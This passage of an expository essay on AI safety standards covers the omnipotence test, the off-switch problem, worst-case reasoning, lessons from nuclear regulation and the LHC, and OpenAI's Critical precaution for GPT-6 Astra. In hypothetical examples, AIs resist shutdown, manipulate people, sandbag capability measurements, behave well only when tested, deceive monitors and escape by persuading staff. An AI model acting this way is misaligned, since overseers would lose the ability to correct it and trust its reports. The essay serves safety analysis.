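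Designers can use this test without believing that an AI could become omnipotent. Chaos alone makes some facts impossible for any machine to know, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise. His Arbital page gives the example of NASA engineers who discover that an alignment of four planets would crash their software and blow up a rocket. They would fix the bug even though the next such alignment is a century away, because a program that fails in one strange case probably handles some more general case wrongly. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that would hurt people if it had unlimited power probably has a more general flaw too.

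He also doubts that anyone could be very confident about how powerful an advanced AI is or how quickly it could act. He accepts that designers may estimate these things, but he doesn't want the AI's safety to depend on their estimates.

### Two ways to behave well

Suppose a shop builds two AIs to handle complaints. The first aims to reduce the number of complaints in the company's database. It would delete them if it could, but it can only read the database, so it answers customers promptly and gives refunds. The second can also send replies and give refunds, but it asks a manager before doing anything else and doesn't look for other ways to bring the number down. During a month of testing, the two behave identically.

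A technician then accidentally gives both AIs permission to edit the database. The first deletes every complaint, while the second carries on as before. Neither has become more intelligent. The first had behaved well only because it couldn't edit the database, and its designers could have discovered this before launch by asking what it would do with unlimited power.

The second AI might also fail the test. If it knew every fact, it would know which sentence would frighten each customer into withdrawing a complaint, and it could send that sentence because it has permission to send replies. Its designers would have to restrict it further, perhaps to replies very similar to ones that managers had already approved. Yudkowsky recommends this kind of design, in which people specify narrowly what an AI may do instead of trying to list everything it may not do. New abilities then don't automatically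 give the AI new options.

Yudkowsky would treat sudden gains in ability similarly. He would prefer an AI that detects its own unexpected improvement and stops until someone has approved it. Having programmers watch the AI and press a pause button works only if they can react in time.

### An AI that wants its off switch

The test follows from a broader rule in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, that people should never run a program that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect the search to fail. Davis wanted to put an AI's off switch where the machine could not reach it. Under this principle, the designer should first make an AI that wants the switch to exist, and then guard the switch.

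Yudkowsky still sees a use for barriers. He wants developers first to assume that every barrier will fail and make the AI safe anyway, then to assume that the safe design has failed too and build barriers that could stop an AI with realistic abilities. For example, they might design an AI not to communicate without permission, and also keep it inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Engineers similarly put a concrete containment shell around a nuclear reactor, even though they don't intend the core to melt. Yudkowsky therefore relies on the limits set by physics and computation only as a backup.

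Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably wants people to be able to switch it off. Suppose an AI's only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. If its designers also make it want the switch to exist, it may keep the switch but stop people from pressing it. If they make it want people to press the switch whenever people wish to, it may try to ensure that people never wish to. If they make it want to shut down when someone presses the switch, it may first build another machine to fetch the coffee. Arbital calls the general problem "a major open problem".

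### Christiano's objection

In the discussion under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned how far the standard should extend. He asked whether an AI with many parts, or a world with many AIs, had to remain safe even if one part or one AI became omniscient and the others did not. He agreed that this would be a good property to have, but called it "pretty ambitious". He did not expect one part to get far ahead without being noticed by the AIs that were designing new AIs. In his view, whether it is useful to design for such gaps depends on whether they are plausible.

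For example, suppose one AI suggests plans and another checks them for harm, and the checker works unless the suggester is at least five times as capable. A supporter of the omnipotence test could ask how anyone knows the real gap is smaller. Christiano anticipated this question and did not find it compelling when people can say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe. If the suggester is only 1.2 times as capable and the ratio changes slowly, he would see little reason to redesign the system for a ratio of a million.

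Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that designers should make the system detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut everything down. He also asked Christiano what would keep the system safe if a large gap did open up. Another participant pointed out that Christiano had only called that situation unlikely, not safe. The discussion ends before anyone settles whether "unlikely" is good enough.

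Even a remote danger justifies a detector that takes an afternoon to install, but if the only remedy is to abandon a useful design, the designers need some reason to expect the danger. Christiano's position is weaker when the evidence comes from a system that might be trying to mislead people. A misaligned suggester could do badly on purpose when someone measured its ability, so that the ratio looked like 1.2 when it was six. A suggester that was far enough ahead might also fool the proposed detector.

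Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, described a less absolute standard in *Robustness to Scale* (2018). He asks whether a design would remain safe, or at least fail gracefully, if the AI became more or less capable, or if one part became more capable than another. He expects AI to improve a great deal, perhaps quickly, so he worries about any plan that works only at today's level. But he concedes that the standard is very hard to meet, so developers may end up relying on less robust designs and carefully keeping them within safe levels of ability.

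The omnipotence test can miss dangers in an AI that is very clever but not omniscient. Garrabrant imagines an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts accordingly. If its predictions were perfect, it would do only what they approved of, but slight errors could multiply until it was pursuing an almost random goal. Designers therefore also have to check whether an AI would be safe at the levels of ability they actually expect.

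Readers of Garrabrant's post repeated Christiano's doubts about gaps in ability between parts. Adam Shimi saw no general reason to expect large gaps, especially when developers train both parts the same way. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Robustness to scale* said that people can often get strong evidence about relative ability, because one small step of training rarely makes a model much better. Another replied that the two parts may have different jobs, and that a model could improve faster at suggesting plans than at checking them. Developers could measure the gap during training, so Christiano is right that its size is partly an empirical question.

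### Reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks that people who assume the worst often confuse several different reasons for doing so (*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, 2021). He says that until the day before he wrote the post, he had himself confused danger from an opponent with danger from a process that has no interest in hurting anyone.

Suppose ten of a building's 1,000 doors are unlocked. Someone who tries one door at random has a 1% chance of getting in, and locking nine of the ten cuts that to 0.1%. But a burglar with time to try every door gets in either way. A misaligned AI is like that burglar. Shlegeris expects it to find a harmful action that ten clever people checking its proposals would miss. It is not reassuring that very few of its possible actions are disastrous, because the AI is looking for those few. To defeat this argument,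 a critic has to show that nobody is searching, that no harmful option exists, or that the search is too hard, which is why encryption is safe.

Training is more like the visitor who picks a door at random. Developers usually train a model by making many small adjustments that improve its score, and this process isn't designed to produce a model that will kill them. It might still do so if most of the models it could produce are misaligned, as some researchers believe. The risk depends on how common such models are, not on whether one exists. If half of the models that training might produce were aligned, Shlegeris says, people would have a 50% chance of survival. Evidence that misaligned models are rare could therefore defeat this argument, but it would not help against an opponent who could choose among them.

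People can also assume the worst because they want a solution that works everywhere. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message. They did not think this was usually true, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening. Similarly, some alignment researchers assume they will have no tools for seeing how a model works internally, because they want a method that does not need them. Showing that the assumption is too pessimistic does not refute this reasoning. A critic would have to show that the assumption makes the problem impossible, or that an easier version would take so much less work to solve that the extra generality is not worth having.

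Another reason is that effort may achieve more in a bad situation than in a good one. Shlegeris imagines that humanity's chance of success, P, depends on how much progress researchers have made compared with how hard the problem is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty)).

A little extra progress then raises P at a rate of P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely but only about 0.01 when the chance of failure is 1% or 99%. The same work is therefore about 25 times as valuable in the uncertain case. So someone who expects things to go well should often work on situations that are worse than they expect, while someone who expects disaster should work on better ones.

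The researcher also has to consider how likely each situation is. Suppose the chance of failure is either 1% or 50%, and the same project would produce equal progress in both cases. The researcher should concentrate on the worse case only if its probability is above about 4%, because 0.04 × 0.25 is about the same as 0.96 × 0.01. Evidence that the worse case is much less likely than this, or that nobody's work could make a difference in it, would defeat the argument.

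Many small dangers can also add up. Shlegeris thinks it unlikely that a terrorist will join the people who label an AI's training data and corrupt the data, but he guesses that there are about 100 equally plausible ways for things to go wrong. If each were independent and had a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A critic could answer by showing that the list is much shorter, or that most of the failures would do little harm because something else would catch them.

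Mary Phuong, who gave Shlegeris suggestions for the post, proposed dividing these arguments into two groups. Some are reasons to believe that things will go badly, such as the presence of an opponent or a set of possible models that are mostly bad. Others are reasons to concentrate on cases where things go badly, whether or not people expect them, such as the cryptographers' wish for a general method and the calculation about where effort achieves most. The argument from many small dangers fits both groups, because each danger is unlikely but the chance that at least one occurs may not be small.

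Phuong's division explains how someone can plan for an omnipotent AI without believing in one, and when such a plan becomes misleading. If a researcher studies a frightening scenario because it is a good place to make progress, her choice is no reason to think the scenario likely. If a newspaper then reports the scenario as a forecast, its readers will mistake what she works on for what she expects.

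### What a good test record can show

The two complaint-handling AIs had equally good records, which suggests that testing how a system usually behaves may reveal little about whether it is safe. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University makes this argument more generally in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). He observes that most AI research rewards good average performance, while safety research has to rule out rare catastrophes. When a system succeeds in 99.9% of cases, he thinks a safety researcher learns more from the other 0.1%.

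If failures are random and a system passes 3,000 tests without one, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. That may be fine for a spelling checker, but aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this through test flights alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of flying without such a failure. Navaie mentions the aviation target only as an analogy, because nobody has the data to calculate a similar figure for AI.

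More tests improve an estimate of how often a system fails if its failures are random, but they may not help with a misaligned AI that can recognise a test. If it behaves well whenever it thinks someone is checking, it can pass three billion tests as easily as 3,000. The statistician's calculation no longer applies because the tests are not a fair sample of its behaviour. Navaie is right that average results are insufficient for such a system. They are still useful for a system that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, although there may be too few tests to rule out a very rare disaster.

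Researchers can improve on ordinary tests by deliberately searching for failures. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about attacking models or making them robust. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie classified the papers alone, so this is only weak evidence of what the field does. He accepts that no finite number of tests, however adversarial, can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose AI to do.

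### How nuclear regulators handle rare disasters

Navaie takes nuclear regulation as a model. He says regulators do not judge safety by expected outcomes, and demand several independent layers of protection and an explicit analysis of uncertainty. But one document he cites, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide for power companies that want to change how they run a reactor, gives averages a larger role than this suggests. The company estimates how much the change would increase the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core, and the NRC starts by comparing the mean of that estimate with its guidelines.

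| Increase in the chance of core damage, per reactor per year | How the NRC normally treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without requiring a figure for the total risk |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the total risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not consider it |

A mean can give substantial weight to bad possibilities. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a change would add a risk of 1 in 10 million, but see a 10% chance that it would add 1 in 10,000. The mean is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or slightly more than 1 in 100,000. The NRC would normally refuse to consider the change, although it is very probably harmless. An AI's average test score is different because a spelling mistake and a catastrophe may each count as one failure.

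The NRC uses the mean but also wants safety margins and several layers of defence, and it distinguishes between kinds of uncertainty. It considers a mean adequate when engineers don't know exactly how often a pump fails. But engineers may also have the wrong model of an accident, or have left something out of the analysis. The NRC says that analysts can't treat these problems in the same formal way, and that the size of a missing risk is difficult or impossible to determine. Most of what people don't know about superintelligence is of these last two kinds. The comparison therefore supports Navaie's demand for more than averages, but for a different reason from the one he gives.

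He also says that high-reliability engineering largely avoids the problem of an intelligent opponent. Nuclear plants do have to prepare for one, but US rules do not assume it is omnipotent. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. They may come in several groups from different directions, have help from an employee, use a bomb on a boat, attack computers, and be willing to die. But the NRC limited them to what private guards "should reasonably have to defend" against. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001, but the NRC disagreed.

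World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the rule also leaves out attacks from the air. One group had petitioned for shields that could protect reactors from a jumbo jet. When the NRC first proposed the rule, it said stronger security at airports and on airlines would give better protection. A reactor's owner can therefore plan for a limited attacker partly because others are responsible for stopping the attacks that the rule leaves out.

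Such limits are easier to set for terrorists than for a superintelligence. The NRC has reviewed threats with intelligence and police agencies since 1979, so it has a record of what human attackers can do. It can also expect the army or the police to deal with an attack too large for the guards. Nobody has a comparable record for a superintelligence, and there may be no stronger force to call.

AI developers have some influence over what an AI wants, an advantage that a reactor's owner doesn't have with terrorists. Yudkowsky's test requires developers to use that influence before relying on external safeguards. The nuclear rules treat the attacker's intentions as fixed and include no similar requirement.

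### When every system fails

Designers might find that no useful AI can pass the test. In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao (2025) claims to have proved something close to this. He calls an AI perfectly safe only if it causes no harm whatever the input. He argues that an AI whose behaviour was picked at random would have zero probability of being perfectly safe, and that checking a very flexible AI for perfect safety would be intractable in the worst case. He concludes that people must limit what AI can do, accept some risk, or find completely new methods.

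These arguments do not show that safe AI is impossible. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half, but anyone can write down one half. Developers likewise do not pick an AI's behaviour at random, so it matters what their training methods tend to produce. A problem that is intractable in general may also have easy cases, as the travelling salesman problem does, so designers could try to build systems that are easy to check. Yao has a stronger case in warning that nobody can currently prove that a highly capable AI is harmless in every situation.

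If every available system fails the omnipotence test, the test can't help anyone choose between them. For example, one AI might become dangerous if it were twice as capable as its designers think, and another only if it were 1,000 times as capable. Both fail, yet almost anyone would rather use the second. With Garrabrant's version, designers can distinguish between them by asking how far each AI's abilities could rise before their safety argument stopped working. They could then compare that margin with their uncertainty about the AI's real abilities, as an engineer compares a bridge's strength with the heaviest traffic it might carry.

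An absolute standard may also discourage useful work. One commenter on *Robustness to scale* worried that someone with a promising but flawed idea would discard it after realising that it did not work at every scale, when more experienced people could have repaired it. Another said that his own designs were safe only while the AI stayed confined. Those designs would fail the omnipotence test, but he knew which assumption he had to protect.

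Passing the test does not by itself make an AI worth building. An AI that shuts itself down whenever anything unexpected happens might be safe with unlimited power, but a hospital could not use it to run an emergency department. If safe systems stop too often, their owners may replace them with less cautious ones. Designers therefore need a separate way to measure usefulness and to decide how much of it to give up for safety.

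The test works better as a way of finding faults than as a condition for approval. Software companies list known bugs, fix the worst first and sometimes release a program before fixing them all. An AI developer could use Yudkowsky's test the same way, to find every place where safety depends on the AI not knowing something or not being able to do it. Some of these assumptions would be easy to remove, as when the shop replaces an AI that wants to delete complaints with one that doesn't. For the rest, the developer would need evidence that the AI has those limits.

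## The Large Hadron Collider: when a safety argument may be wrong

Anyone who relies on a limit also relies on an argument that the limit exists, and that argument may contain a mistake. Physicists faced this problem when people feared that particle colliders would destroy the Earth. A collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study the debris. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the European physics laboratory CERN in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva. In 2008, as CERN prepared to switch on the LHC, Physics World reported that two men had filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop it from doing so.

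People worried about three disasters. A collision might create a microscopic black hole that consumed the planet from the inside. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which would convert every atomic nucleus it touched into more strange matter. Or it might cause vacuum decay, a shift of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

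### Collisions in nature

The physicists' main reply was that similar collisions happen all the time. Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some of them hit the Earth with far more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, expected the LHC's two largest detectors to record about 2 × 10¹⁷ proton collisions between them. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with enough energy to match those collisions have hit the Earth since it formed, so nature has already carried out the LHC's whole programme here more than 100,000 times. The Sun has about 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, which makes about a billion programmes there. (CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, a summary for the public, gives a figure of about a million for the Earth, but a tenfold difference hardly affects the argument.)

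Jaffe, Busza and colleagues had used the same reasoning in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which assessed an older American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), that smashes gold nuclei together. They cited an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. None of them caused vacuum decay. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the chance that any would cause it was at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

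### How later reports repaired earlier ones

A safety group at CERN reported in 2003 that there was no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC. The Earth has survived collisions with cosmic rays, but these do not reproduce the LHC's collisions exactly. A cosmic ray hits an atom that is nearly at rest, so the debris keeps moving, as it does when a moving car hits a parked one. The LHC's collisions are head-on, like a crash between two equal cars that stop where they meet. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might therefore fly straight through the Earth and out into space, while one made in the LHC might stay here. The Earth's survival would then be poor evidence that a black hole made in the LHC was harmless.

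Physicists were also confident because Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes lose energy as radiation, and that a microscopic one would vanish almost instantly. But nobody had observed this radiation, and some physicists hoped to test Hawking's theory at the LHC. Critics reasonably asked why anyone should rely on the theory for safety before the LHC had tested it.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano therefore assumed that Hawking was wrong about black holes evaporating and worked out the consequences. Most black holes from a collider would start with an electric charge. A charged black hole would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, even if a cosmic ray had made it, so the survival of both is good evidence that such black holes are harmless. A black hole that couldn't evaporate probably couldn't lose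 its charge either, because that would take a quantum process very similar to the one Hawking described.

Giddings and Mangano then assumed that a black hole could become neutral anyway. In the theories that allow the LHC to make black holes at all, gravity is unusually strong below a certain distance, and how fast a black hole grows depends on that distance. If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole could not do significant damage to the Earth within the natural lifetime of the solar system, even if it grew at the fastest possible rate. If the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have created black holes that came to rest in very dense stars, such as white dwarfs, and consumed them even at the slowest possible rate. But astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies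 at any distance.

The case against strangelets had a similar history. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without turning the Moon into strange matter. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz noted that this would prove nothing if only slow-moving strangelets from gold collisions were dangerous. They looked instead at collisions in interstellar space, whose products end up in stars. A dangerous strangelet would make its star explode, and astronomers see too few explosions for this to happen often. Others then suggested strangelets that decayed before they reached a star but lasted long enough to destroy a laboratory. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) examined several such loopholes. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no bound could hold under arbitrarily bad assumptions about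 physics, but they thought the theoretical case was sufficient without one.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found a more basic mistake in how both groups described their results. Dar and his colleagues had calculated that the risk over RHIC's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, and 50 million times 2 × 10⁻⁸ is 1, so their bound did not rule out the Earth's near-certain destruction in that time. Kent also multiplied the ten-year bound by the world's population of six billion, which gives 120 expected deaths, and doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. An early version of Jaffe and colleagues' report had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable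 margin of error, a remark they removed after Kent criticised it. Kent stressed that these figures were upper limits, and that the true risk might well be zero.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different gap. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's long survival is biased evidence. Even if vacuum decay typically destroyed each region of space every 10,000 years, the inhabitants of a very lucky region would see a history of billions of years without it. For black holes and strangelets, they relied on the survival of objects whose destruction would not have killed us, such as the other planets and very old stars. For vacuum decay, they argued that if it were common, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per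 year.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this repair was also mistaken. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting a few billion years doesn't depend on when it formed, so we can't infer the rate from its formation date. He seems right about asteroids and black holes, which can't destroy a planet before it exists. But vacuum decay would also stop new planets from forming, and Tegmark and Bostrom need the date mainly for their argument about vacuum decay.

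### The chance that the argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the gap. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used this history to show how people should read any report that puts the risk of a disaster very low. When experts calculate a probability, they are really calculating what it would be if their argument were sound. The overall probability also depends on what happens if it isn't:

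P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues imagine a reader who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe will happen. For that reader, the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

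The possibility that a safety argument is flawed matters more when the calculated risk is smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. But no physicist's reasoning is that reliable. If the argument had just a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw left a one in a million chance of disaster, the total probability of disaster would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰.

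Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one statistical estimate, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 1–2% of the drug doses given in hospitals are wrong, even though the staff know that a mistake could kill someone. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

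These figures are only a rough guide to a collider. Many of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying that need not have changed a paper's conclusion, and physicists have checked the LHC's safety case much more carefully than anyone checks an ordinary medical paper. But many flawed papers never get retracted. An argument with many steps also has many chances to fail. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument about strangelets by Dar and his colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk Dar's team calculated.

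An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because he didn't know about radioactivity, which provides extra heat. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the relevant theory, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Checking the calculations would have caught that mistake, but not the gap in Kelvin's theory.

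### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at 0.001. There is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, and if it is, the risk is 0.1. The total is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009 + 0.01 = 0.0109.

The total is about 11 times the risk in the original argument, and about 92% of it comes from the second term. The table gives the total after three possible improvements.

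| Change to the invented example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0109 |
| The risk under a sound argument falls from 0.001 to zero | 0.0100 |
| The chance that the argument is unsound falls from 10% to 5% | 0.0060 |
| The risk under an unsound argument falls from 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.0019 |

If a better calculation reduced the original risk estimate to zero, the total would fall by only about 8%. Someone with a month to work on safety should therefore look for mistakes in the argument, or prepare for the possibility that it fails, before refining the original number. Even a claim that disaster is "impossible" leaves some risk, because the claim may be wrong.

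### Arguments that an AI is safe or that disaster is certain

In an inability argument, a developer claims that a system is safe because it is not capable of causing a particular harm. For example, a developer might say that its AI cannot escape because it cannot break into computers. The theory would be wrong if the AI could escape without breaking into anything, perhaps by persuading an employee to copy it. The model would be wrong if the developer's tests did not measure the AI's real skill at hacking. Someone could also record the test results incorrectly.

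Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million if the AI really lacks the ability. Suppose also that the argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and that the risk is 1% if it is. That risk is only 1% because an AI that could escape might not try, and people might stop it if it did. The total risk is still about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is about 500 times the developer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

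The same applies to an argument that an AI would fail because it lacks one of RAND's four requirements for causing extinction, since the list might be incomplete. An inability argument can also fail to show that we are safe even when every fact in it is true, as the pinball calculation showed.

Arguments that catastrophe is nearly certain can be unsound too. Ord and colleagues note that uncertainty about an argument lowers a very high estimate just as it raises a very low one. Suppose that someone's case for catastrophe has five steps, that each step has an independent 90% chance of being right, and that the risk is 99% if all five are right. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the risk is otherwise 10%, the total is

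0.99 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.41 ≈ 0.63.

These figures are also invented, but they show that a person can find every step of an argument convincing and still have good reason to be less confident in its conclusion. The correction raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 37%, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether safety work is hopeless, but a 63% risk is still appalling. The correction can make a seemingly negligible risk serious, but it usually doesn't stop a near-certain risk from being serious.

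### Is the second term just a guess?

One objection is that nobody knows the risk if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what it is for the LHC. The estimate of total risk therefore depends largely on a guess. In the first worked example, changing that guess from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the total to about 0.05, while changing it to 0.0001 would lower the total to about 0.0009.

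People can still use the formula in reverse, by starting from the risk they would accept. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure. A physicist might reply that a flaw in one safety argument is not evidence that black holes will destroy the Earth. The LHC would still have to create black holes, which it cannot do under standard gravitational theory, and they would have to be stable, stay on Earth and grow quickly. These conditions are a good reason to expect a figure well below 0.15%, although someone should check this argument too.

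Estimates for AI have no better basis. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing also has consequences, people have to work with rough expert judgements.

A more worrying objection is that the formula can make any alarm look serious. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so a frightening enough story might seem to justify banning pencils. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This answer doesn't work when someone invents a detailed mechanism. People then have to examine the mechanism, which is sometimes easy.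 When critics worried that a nitrogen tank in the LHC's tunnel might start a runaway fusion reaction, CERN replied that the tunnel contained no such tanks.

A related problem, "Pascal's mugging", arises when someone claims that the stakes are so enormous that even a tiny probability should decide what we do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people give are far from tiny. That is true of many published estimates, including those from the 2016 survey of AI researchers that Ord cited, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right. It also doesn't justify taking a negligible risk and adding a large invented number for the case where the experts are wrong, and anyone who does that needs to give a reason for the number.

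### Reducing the chance of a mistake

Another argument for safety that does not depend on the first can reduce the second term. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%. With three, the chance that all fail is 0.1%. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for this approach. If black holes do not evaporate as Hawking expected, the argument about electric charge still applies, and if that fails too, the evidence from dense stars remains.

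But arguments that look separate may share an assumption. Kent warned that the evidence from cosmic rays was not independent of the theoretical case against strangelets, because physicists needed theory to interpret the evidence. If several arguments all need an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%, no matter how many there are.

Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. Another safeguard is to test the safety argument's predictions about ordinary events. Ellis and colleagues argued that the LHC was unlikely to create strangelets because its collisions would be too hot for them to hold together, and predicted which particles physicists would see if this was right. According to CERN, the first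 data from colliding heavy nuclei confirmed the main parts of that argument in 2011.

Outside reviewers can find mistakes that the original experts missed, as Kent did. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, which wanted to run the machine. CERN then had the review checked by its Scientific Policy Committee, a body of 20 external scientists, five of whom examined it in detail. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* lists the five, who included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The full committee endorsed their findings unanimously. This was a serious check, but the reviewers belonged to a profession that was eager for the LHC's results. Kent had called for reviewers with no stake in the experiment, and for people to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone calculated the actual risk.

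### Where the comparison with AI fails

If Giddings and Mangano made an error about white dwarfs, the error would not make black holes any more likely to form at the collider. But a misaligned AI might search for the flaw in its developer's safety argument and use it. The risk when a safety argument is wrong could therefore be much higher for an AI than for a collider, even if the two arguments were equally likely to be wrong.

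An AI might also defeat several safety arguments with one ability. A developer might argue that its AI cannot hack, does not want to escape and would be caught if it tried. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be 0.1%. But an AI that was good enough at deception could hide its hacking skill, fake its motives and mislead the people watching it. If there were a 5% chance that the AI was that good at deception, the chance that all three arguments failed would be at least 5%, which is 50 times as high. Developers can reduce this problem by including an argument that does not depend on the AI's honesty, such as one based on how much computing power it can access.

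Physicists could defend the LHC by pointing to billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions at higher energies, but nobody can point to earlier superintelligences that left their planets unharmed. Developers can learn from the growing record of how existing AIs behave, but those AIs are weaker than the one they want to know about. Physicists would have been in a similar position if every cosmic ray ever measured had carried less energy than the particles in the LHC.

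## GPT-6 Astra: deciding when tests cannot show a limit

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide how to treat its new model, GPT-6 Astra, before it knew how dangerous the model was. Astra is not a superintelligence, but the decision was a small version of the problem one would pose. OpenAI's tests no longer showed that Astra's abilities were limited enough to make it safe, but they had not yet shown that its abilities exceeded that limit.

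### What "Critical" means

OpenAI made its decision under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. The policy is meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level would make existing dangers significantly worse, and one at Critical, the highest level, would create a new kind of danger.

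In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected ("hardened") critical systems, and work out how to exploit them, without human help. The second is that it can invent and carry out a whole attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it requires them during development too, because such a model could do damage from inside the company. The framework also commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

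### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6, High. In that model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI explained that GPT-5.6 could find flaws and parts of attacks but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets on its own.

Astra's early results were too good for the same explanation. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

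OpenAI's safety advisers normally decide from the evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August the company reversed the burden of proof and took precautions because nobody could show that Astra had not crossed the threshold. It worked from a worst-case assumption for the next 25 days.

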